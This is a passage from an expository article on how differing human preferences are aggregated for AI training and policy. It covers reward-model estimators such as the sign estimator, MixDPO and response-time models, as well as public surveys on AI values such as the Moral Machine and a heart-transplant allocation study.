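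If the minority valued the option at −1,000, the average would fall to about −299, but the option would still win 51% of the time. More comparisons of this kind would not help, because a person who almost never chooses an option can hardly show stronger dislike by choosing it less.

Aouad and colleagues also showed more generally that if the differences between responses on each feature follow a normal distribution, the fitted utilities are proportional to a weighted average of everyone's utilities. A person's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over pairs of responses, where p is their chance of choosing the first response in a pair. People with strong preferences get less weight because their choices are more predictable. A choice that someone would make 60% of the time contributes 0.24 to the average, and one they would make 99% of the time contributes 0.01.

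The size of this discount depends on how strong the preferences are. If there is a single feature, one person's utility differences have a standard deviation of 1, and a second person's preferences are ten times as strong, the second person would have ten times the first's influence in an average of utilities. Under the formula, they have only about 1.9 times as much. If the first person's standard deviation were 0.1, the ratio would be about 8. As a person's utilities grow, their weight shrinks at about the same rate, so their influence levels off. Aouad and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they say that people with extremely strong preferences have no influence on the fit.

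Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer wants. A majority vote would also pick the option that 70% of people mildly like, and many people would accept that outcome. The argument also depends on everyone's random term having the same spread, but a person who chooses consistently may just be paying more attention. Giving that person more influence would then reward careful labelling rather than strong preferences, though that could still be sensible.

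### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose the sign estimator, which chooses the utility function that predicts the most labels correctly. It uses only which response the majority prefers. Standard training instead fits the size of each majority, which depends on how people differ as well as on their average utility.

This works if people's utilities are symmetric around the average, so that a utility 3 above it is as common as one 3 below it. Two responses with the same average utility then each win half the time, because the deviations cancel. Raising one response's average utility raises everyone's chance of choosing it, so the response with the higher average always wins a majority. Symmetry holds in the most common form of mixed logit because its coefficients follow a normal distribution.

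Standard training can go wrong even with symmetric utilities. In an example adapted from the paper, half of people value detail at 2 and humour at −1, while the other half value detail at 0 and humour at 1. On average, detail is worth 1 and humour is worth 0. If the two features vary independently and follow normal distributions, the standard reward model still gives humour almost a quarter of the value of detail. The people who like humour have weaker preferences overall, so the formula gives them more weight. Given enough data, the sign estimator would value humour at 0.

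But it fails in the case with +1 and −10, where 70% of people have utilities 3.3 above the average and 30% have utilities 7.7 below it, which is far from symmetric. The option still wins a majority, and the sign estimator makes the same mistake as standard training.

The researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 "digital twins", simulated people based on real people's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each twin was to prefer one response over another, for 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted a separate utility function to each twin, treated these functions as the truth and used them to generate new choices. They then measured the angle between the estimated utilities and the true average, where 0° is a perfect match and 90° means no relation. The angle was 63° with standard training and 41° with the sign estimator. The share of pairs ranked in the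 wrong order fell from 12% to 8%.

These utilities did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method can tolerate some violations. The twins did not disagree much, though. For a typical pair of responses, two twins' chances of preferring the first differed by about 10 percentage points. When the researchers exaggerated the differences between twins, both methods made more errors and the sign estimator's advantage grew.

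The sign estimator's error falls with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data. The estimator also recovers only the direction of the average utilities, not their size, so developers have to set the strength of the KL penalty separately.

### Mixed logit in DPO

Econometricians usually handle preference heterogeneity with a mixed logit. McFadden and Kenneth Train showed in 2000 that this model can approximate any random utility model under mild conditions, provided the analyst is free to choose which coefficients vary and how. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, brought a restricted version into direct preference optimization (DPO). Ordinary DPO multiplies the reward difference between two responses, Δ, by a fixed number β. MixDPO draws β from a distribution, which the researchers fit along with the language model:

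Loss = −average of log E[σ(βΔ)],

where E is the average over that distribution. They tried two distributions, the lognormal and the gamma, both of which keep β positive.

The team trained two small language models on three sets of human comparisons. PRISM and Community Alignment contain judgements from varied groups of people, often on questions about values, while Anthropic HH deals with helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4-Turbo then compared each trained model's responses with those of the same model before preference training. The table gives the percentage of these comparisons that the trained model won.

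| Dataset | Language model | DPO | MixDPO, lognormal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Pythia-2.8B | 51.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| PRISM | Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Community Alignment | Pythia-2.8B | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6 |
| Community Alignment | Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| Anthropic HH | Pythia-2.8B | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| Anthropic HH | Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9 |

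The gamma version achieved the headline gain of 11.2 points on PRISM with Pythia, but it did much worse than DPO on Anthropic HH. The lognormal version never did worse than DPO, but most of its gains were small.

It is also unclear whether the gains came from modelling differences between people. Because β is always positive, everyone in the model ranks the responses in the same order and differs only in how consistently they follow it. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model the strength of preferences but not their direction. MixDPO therefore cannot represent a population in which 70% like an option and 30% hate it. Averaging over β also changes how heavily the loss penalizes surprising labels, which could help even if everyone had identical preferences. The results are harder to interpret because GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, and its verdicts may not reflect the range of views among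 PRISM's annotators.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, borrow a related model from choice research. They multiply a shared reward by a number that depends on information about the annotator, such as age or education. They interpret a high number as expertise or rationality, whereas Imai and colleagues interpret a high β as a strong preference, but choices alone can't show which interpretation is right.

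### Response times

Response times may help separate these explanations. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, used the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options and chooses when it reaches a boundary, b for one option or −b for the other. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed v, equal to the difference in utility. The probability of choosing the first option is σ(2bv), which has the Bradley–Terry form. The model also predicts that people with strong preferences answer faster.

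With b = 0.5, the choice probabilities in the case with +1 and −10 do not change. The average response time is (b/v) tanh(bv), which gives 0.23 units of time for the majority and 0.05 for the minority. If the minority valued the option at −1,000, they would answer about a hundred times faster. Response times therefore provide information about the strength of preferences that is missing from the choices.

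Echenique and colleagues proved that choices and response times together are enough to recover the average utility, even if each person is anonymous and makes only one choice. They estimate b from the response times, so they do not need to know it in advance. In simulations, the error of their method kept shrinking as the sample grew, while the error of the standard method stopped falling. They also tested both methods on data from 98 people who chose between a smaller payment today and $10 later. The standard method's estimate was already within about 7° of the average of the participants' separately estimated preferences, and using response times reduced the gap to about 4°.

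The team has not tested the method on comparisons of language-model responses, partly because the standard datasets don't record response times. The main version assumes that everyone has the same boundary, meaning that they are equally cautious. If caution varied, a cautious person with strong preferences could look like a hasty person with weak ones. Reading time would probably cause further trouble, since an annotator may spend most of a minute reading two long answers and only a few seconds choosing. The team discusses how to adjust for time not spent deciding, but the adjustment would be much larger for long texts than for a choice between two payments.

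### Does a reward model need a choice model?

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that a reward model need not describe human choice accurately, as long as it puts responses in the right order. If a developer generates 500 responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, changing the rewards without changing their order doesn't affect which response is kept. Bradley–Terry is therefore one option among several. Their alternative trains an ordinary classifier on individual responses to predict whether each one won its comparison, and uses the classifier's score as the reward.

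A study first released in 2024 compared Bradley–Terry models with classifiers in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two datasets. The classifiers generally did better, especially when many labels were wrong, while Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% were wrong. The labels came from existing reward models, with noise that followed a logistic curve, so Bradley–Terry's assumption about choice was correct in these runs. That the classifiers still often did better suggests that other aspects of training can matter more than having the right choice model.

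However, the runs can't show what happens when people disagree, because each dataset had only one underlying set of preferences. With a mixed population, developers first have to decide which order is right. In the case with +1 and −10, the majority's order is the reverse of the order by average utility.

When developers train a language model with a KL penalty, the size of the rewards matters as well as their order, because larger differences in reward move the model further from its starting point. Sun and colleagues tested their reward models only by picking the best of 500 responses, which depends only on the order of the rewards.

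*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models trained on human ratings with reward models trained on human preferences. Annotators rated each response in a pair and also said which one they preferred and by how much. The best model trained on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two responses. The best Bradley–Terry model, trained on the preferences, did about as well, with a score of 92.7. It gave more weight to stronger preferences, which helped, since a plain Bradley–Terry model scored 91.5.

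Asking people how strongly they prefer a response is simpler than timing them, though it brings back the problem that people use rating scales differently. Wang and colleagues also removed pairs on which annotators disagreed widely or had no clear overall preference. This makes sense if disagreement is mostly error, but it discards the pairs for which differences between people's preferences matter most.

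None of these language-model experiments is much like the BART forecast, in which commuters could have proved McFadden's team wrong by behaving differently. A simulation tests whether a method can recover utilities that the researchers already know, a useful check that isn't possible with Bay Area commuters because nobody knows their true average utilities. A higher win rate in training runs such as those for MixDPO doesn't directly show that a method predicts new people's choices or has found their average utility. Developers could run a test closer to the BART forecast by predicting how people who supplied no labels will choose between a new language model's responses, and then asking them.

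## Surveys that ask the public how AI should weigh competing values

When people choose between chatbot responses, it is often unclear which feature they preferred. Some researchers therefore use conjoint surveys and MaxDiff to study how the public weighs values such as accuracy, fairness, explanation and human control in AI systems. The resulting weights could guide how engineers design these systems, what regulators require of them or how developers train them.

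Political scientists run many of these surveys and often report average marginal component effects (AMCEs) instead of part-worths. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) introduced the measure. An AMCE is the average change in the chance that people choose an option when one of its attributes changes level. The average covers all respondents, all combinations of the option's other attributes and all competing options. Because researchers randomize the levels, they can estimate an AMCE by subtracting one percentage from another, without assuming a logit or any other choice model.

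Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 US adults to imagine seeking a diagnosis for a rash from an AI system. Each person made six choices between two visits that varied on six attributes. Having a clinician present had an average marginal component effect (AMCE) of 0.184, meaning people chose about 59% of the visits with a clinician and 41% of those without. In about half the pairs, both visits had a clinician or neither did, so this attribute could not affect the choice. When only one visit had a clinician, people chose it about 68% of the time (50% plus the AMCE).

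Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration had an AMCE of 0.111, and certification by the local hospital 0.078. Whether performance or human oversight counts as more important depends on the range of performance that the researchers include. Compared with an AI worse than a general practitioner, which few hospitals would knowingly use, an AI as good as a general practitioner had an AMCE of 0.191, and one better than a specialist had an AMCE of 0.325. Over that full range, performance seemed to matter most. But improving the AI from as good as a general practitioner to better than a specialist added only 0.134, less than a clinician did.

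### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known early survey of this kind, an online game about self-driving cars that collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players chose who should die when a car's brakes failed and it could not save everyone. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age and sex, and whether they were crossing legally.

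Players most strongly preferred to save humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The chance of sparing younger people was 0.49 higher than the chance of sparing older people. Each of these dilemmas set a younger group against an older one, so players saved the younger group about 75% of the time. The result for age is closer to the result for a clinician when both are expressed as rates in direct contests (75% and 68%) than when they are expressed as effect sizes (0.49 and 0.184).

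Countries fell into three broad clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in one that included Latin America. Awad and colleagues point out that countries culturally closer to the United States also gave answers more similar to those from the United States, which suggests the answers reflect real cultural differences. However, the players had chosen to visit the website, so they do not represent their countries.

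In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to turn such choices into decisions. They fit a random utility model to each person's choices, then combine the models into a single summary of everyone's preferences. When a new dilemma arises, the system uses the summary to predict how the voters would rank the options, and a voting rule picks the winner. The system can therefore decide cases that nobody has judged, much as McFadden's model could forecast the use of a railway before it opened.

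A more recent study, *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), treats countries as voters. It fits a Bradley–Terry model with 24 moral features to the Moral Machine answers from each of 137 countries, and each country votes for the option with the higher utility. This method gives small countries as much influence as large ones, hides disagreement within countries, and ignores how strongly each country prefers its option. These are choices about fairness that a better statistical fit would not settle.

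### Equal weights and unequal people

Kieslich, Keller and Starke (2022), in *Artificial intelligence ethics by design*, surveyed 1,099 people in Germany about an AI system that detects tax fraud. Respondents saw eight versions of the system, with a green tick for each ethical principle it satisfied and a red cross for each it did not. They rated each version from 1 to 7. On average, accountability added 0.80 points, fairness, privacy and security 0.66 each, accuracy 0.64 and explainability 0.57. "Machine autonomy", meaning no human supervision, added 0.32. Kieslich and colleagues concluded that the public considers the principles about equally important overall.

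They also sorted respondents into five groups with very different priorities. The table gives each group's rating of the version that satisfied all seven principles and its average rating of the other versions.

| Group | Share of respondents | All seven principles | Other versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethically Concerned | 31.4% | 6.34 | 2.07 |
| Indifferent | 24.3% | 4.40 | 3.37 |
| Safety Concerned | 15.2% | 6.14 | 2.88 |
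| Fairness Concerned | 15.1% | 6.05 | 2.79 |
| Human in the Loop | 14.0% | 2.82 | 3.70 |

The Safety Concerned cared about privacy, security and accountability, while the Fairness Concerned cared about fairness, accuracy and accountability. The Human in the Loop group gave its lowest rating to the system with every tick, because one of those ticks meant no human supervision. Kieslich and colleagues had removed 104 people who rated every version the same. Some of them may have been answering carelessly, but if they were all indifferent, the indifferent group's share would be 31% instead of 24%.

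The largest group's equal weights are also less informative than they look, because all-or-nothing ratings would produce them too. One of the eight versions satisfied every principle, and each of the other seven satisfied exactly three. Suppose someone rates the first version 6 and all the others 2. For any principle, the four versions that satisfy it average (6 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 3 and the four that don't average 2, so every principle gets a part-worth of 1. The Ethically Concerned answered almost exactly like this.

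Their part-worths imply a rating of about −1.1 for a system that satisfies no principles, but the scale starts at 1, so the additive model fails for them. They may want a system that is good in every respect, or they may just dislike red crosses, but it is hard to tell from their ratings which principle they would give up for another. The regression estimates eight numbers from each person's eight ratings, so it fits perfectly even when the additive model is wrong.

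### Trading fairness against errors

Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, showed respondents numbers, whereas Kieslich and colleagues had shown ticks and crosses. About 9,000 Americans chose between pairs of human or algorithmic decision-makers, who either approved bank loans or decided which defendants to release before trial. For the release decisions, respondents saw the rate of crime by defendants released by mistake, and the shares of white and minority defendants wrongly kept in jail. Bansak and Paulson defined unfairness as the gap between those two shares.

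Each extra percentage point of crime lowered an option's chance of being chosen by 1.1 points. An extra point of wrongful detention lowered it by 0.8 points for minority defendants and 0.6 for white defendants, and an extra point in the gap between the two rates lowered it by 0.2. Closing a 20-point gap therefore raised the chance as much as lowering both detention rates by about 3 points.

Respondents still took harm to minorities into account. Suppose a judge wrongly jails 40% of minority defendants and 20% of white ones. Cutting the minority rate to 20% would raise the judge's chance of being chosen by 20 points, 16 for the lower rate and 4 for the equality. Raising the white rate to 40% would also close the gap but would lower the judge's chance by 8 points. Respondents mainly wanted fewer wrongful detentions and gave more weight to those of minority defendants.

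When asked directly for their top priority in the release scenario, however, 26% of respondents named fairness and only 20% named a low rate of wrongful detention. Respondents may support fairness more in principle than in practice, or may have felt that they ought to mention it. Their choices may also understate their concern for fairness, because the survey showed the two rates but left respondents to work out the gap between them. Bansak and Paulson found nearly the same effect among slower and faster respondents, which is some evidence against this last explanation. Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, also found that support for algorithms with more equal effects fell sharply as the loss of accuracy grew.

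When people chose between a human and an algorithm, they picked the human 7.6 percentage points more often for release decisions and 4.3 points more often for loans, although the two performed equally well on average. In the release scenario, a crime rate about 8 points lower under the algorithm could offset this preference.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) asked about regulation rather than individual systems. The survey, conducted in December 2025, covered 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Each proposal prioritized either safety or innovation, relied on either governments or technology firms, and worked either nationally or internationally. People chose safety-focused proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-focused ones, a difference about four times as large as for either of the other attributes.

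The average again hid some disagreement. The preference for safety was not statistically significant in China, and Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by firms. The proposals also gave no amounts, so respondents could not know whether safety would delay a new product by a month or prevent it altogether. The result therefore does not show how much innovation people would give up.

### From choices to a transplant policy

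Few researchers have built an AI system from the weights they measured. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues did so for US donor heart allocation in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026). Earlier surveys often asked which of two patients should receive an organ. Zilberstein and colleagues instead asked people to compare outcomes for the whole system, because people may know what they want the system to achieve without knowing which rule would achieve it. The outcomes covered six measures, including years of life gained per heart, survival on the waiting list, transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups and the distance hearts travel.

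They assumed that a person's utility is a weighted sum of the six measures, with weights that add up to 1. An algorithm chose questions to narrow down the weights. With only two measures, each scaled from 0 to 1, someone who prefers scores of 0.8 and 0.2 to scores of 0.2 and 0.8 must put more than half the weight on the first measure. The next question might offer 0.5 and 0.2 against 0.3 and 0.8. Choosing the first pair would mean the first measure's weight is above 0.75. After up to 30 questions, a second procedure took over. It is guaranteed to reach a chosen precision if people answer consistently.

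Twenty-six people from academic communities completed the survey, making an average of 40 comparisons each. Their fitted utilities correctly predicted 76% of their answers to ten further questions. Averaging everyone's weights gave 0.37 to years of life gained, 0.28 to survival on the waiting list and 0.04 to distance. Because each person's weights add up to 1, nobody gets extra influence by caring more about the subject overall.

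The next step was to find a policy that maximizes this average utility. Using records from January to March 2019, a computer calculated the best possible allocation given full information about which hearts and patients would arrive. A neural network then learned to imitate those decisions without information about future arrivals. In a simulation of the following nine months, the network achieved 95% of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for current US policy.

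A simple rule that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years of life reached 92%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the survey. The main difference was that the survey-based policy gave transplants to 66% of patients from disadvantaged communities, compared with 61% under the simple rule. The large weight on waiting-list survival made little difference because the survival rate was between 87.3% and 87.6% under every policy. The 95% score is based on the preferences of 26 people, and patients or surgeons might weigh the outcomes differently.

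There appears to be no published example of a developer training a general-purpose model on weights from a conjoint or MaxDiff survey. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) write more broadly in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that widely available models do not yet use methods from social choice theory or methods designed to represent a plurality of values. One practical difficulty is that a developer would need to score every response for truthfulness before giving truthfulness a weight, whereas hospitals can count transplants and deaths.

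### What "truthfulness" means

Because conjoint researchers choose the attributes themselves, they can overlook differences in what people want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale instead studied open-ended answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries about how AI should behave, collected for the PRISM dataset. Truthfulness was the only value that more than a quarter of people asked for (49%), but they meant different things by it. Some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the AI to offer unpopular views. A survey with "truthfulness" as an attribute would show them all the same label, so the weight it estimated would be hard to act on.

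Researchers can reduce this problem by collecting open-ended answers first and turning them into specific levels, such as "cites a source for each claim". Kieslich and colleagues did define each principle in a sentence, and Zilberstein and colleagues used quantities. Open-ended answers can't replace the choices, because they show what comes to mind, not what people would give up for it. They are also hard to classify. Two people who independently coded a sample of the PRISM answers reached only moderate agreement.

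Specific levels don't fully solve the problem, because some people wanted one behaviour by default and another on request. A survey would have to vary the situation as well as the AI's behaviour to capture this.

### Whether the answers last

A survey is a poor basis for policy if people would answer differently a few months later. Vo, Woode and Chen (2026), in *Test-Retest Reliability of Case 1 Best-Worst Scaling*, gave Australians the same MaxDiff survey about AI in healthcare twice, six months apart. The relative importance of the 20 items was similar both times, with avoiding harm, accuracy and privacy at the top. Involving patients and the public in AI development was among the least important items, which counts slightly against the idea of building AI on public surveys.

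The analysis included only the 316 people who reported that their attitudes towards AI had not changed, so it shows that MaxDiff gives repeatable results when opinions are stable, but not how stable the public's opinions are. The researchers also compared importance across groups of people, and a group's average can stay the same while individuals change their minds in opposite directions.

Random inconsistency is less of a problem for averages than real changes of opinion are. If people pick the wrong option by mistake 10% of the time, whatever the options are, every average marginal component effect shrinks by a fifth and their order stays the same. A policy built on answers from one person, or from 26, is more vulnerable to such mistakes.

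### When the average disagrees with the majority

An AMCE combines the direction of people's preferences with their strength. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) showed in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that it can therefore be positive even when most people don't want the feature, although readers often take a positive AMCE to mean that most people do.

Suppose a survey varies whether an AI system is accurate and whether a human reviews its decisions. Sixty percent of people care most about accuracy but prefer no review when accuracy is equal. The other 40% care most about having human review. When only one of two systems has review, the minority always chooses it. The majority chooses it only when it is also more accurate, which happens a quarter of the time. The system with review therefore wins 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 55% of these comparisons. Human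 review has an AMCE of +0.05, although most people would rather not have it.

Defenders of the AMCE reply that the strength of people's preferences should count. In an election, a candidate's share of the vote depends on which features change people's votes. Most voters might slightly prefer a right-handed candidate, but that would hardly matter if they cared far more about everything else. An AMCE correctly shows how a feature affects a candidate's average share of the vote, whatever preferences produce that effect.

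This is a good reply for a company that wants to know how many customers will choose its product. It is weaker for a government deciding whether to require human review, because an AMCE measures an attribute's strength only relative to the other attributes in the survey. If every system in the example were equally accurate, the same people would choose the system with review only 40% of the time, and the AMCE would be −0.10, so the researchers' decision to vary accuracy would have reversed the apparent preference.

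### From preferences to norms

Even a perfect measurement of people's preferences would not settle whether an AI system should follow them. Moral Machine players tended to save executives over homeless people and athletes over overweight people, but few would conclude that cars should protect the homeless less. In 2017, a German government commission proposed that self-driving cars should make no distinction based on personal features such as age, which conflicts with players' preference for saving the young, one of the strongest in the game. Players also had no way to make the car ignore such features, so the game shows whom people save when they have to choose, not whether they want cars to make these distinctions.

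Awad and colleagues argue that policymakers need to know what the public thinks, though they do not claim that the public should decide. In their account, policymakers will have to justify any departure from public opinion, especially after a self-driving car kills a child. People may also refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose rules they find unacceptable. On this view, the surveys help predict how people will react to a policy, but the policy still needs its own justification.

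Policymakers could also give the public's weights a limited role. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to choose the policy with the highest total utility among those that keep harm to any person or group below a set limit. This would prevent a large majority with mild preferences from imposing severe harm on a few people. Someone has to set the limit, and that decision needs a moral or political argument as well as a survey.
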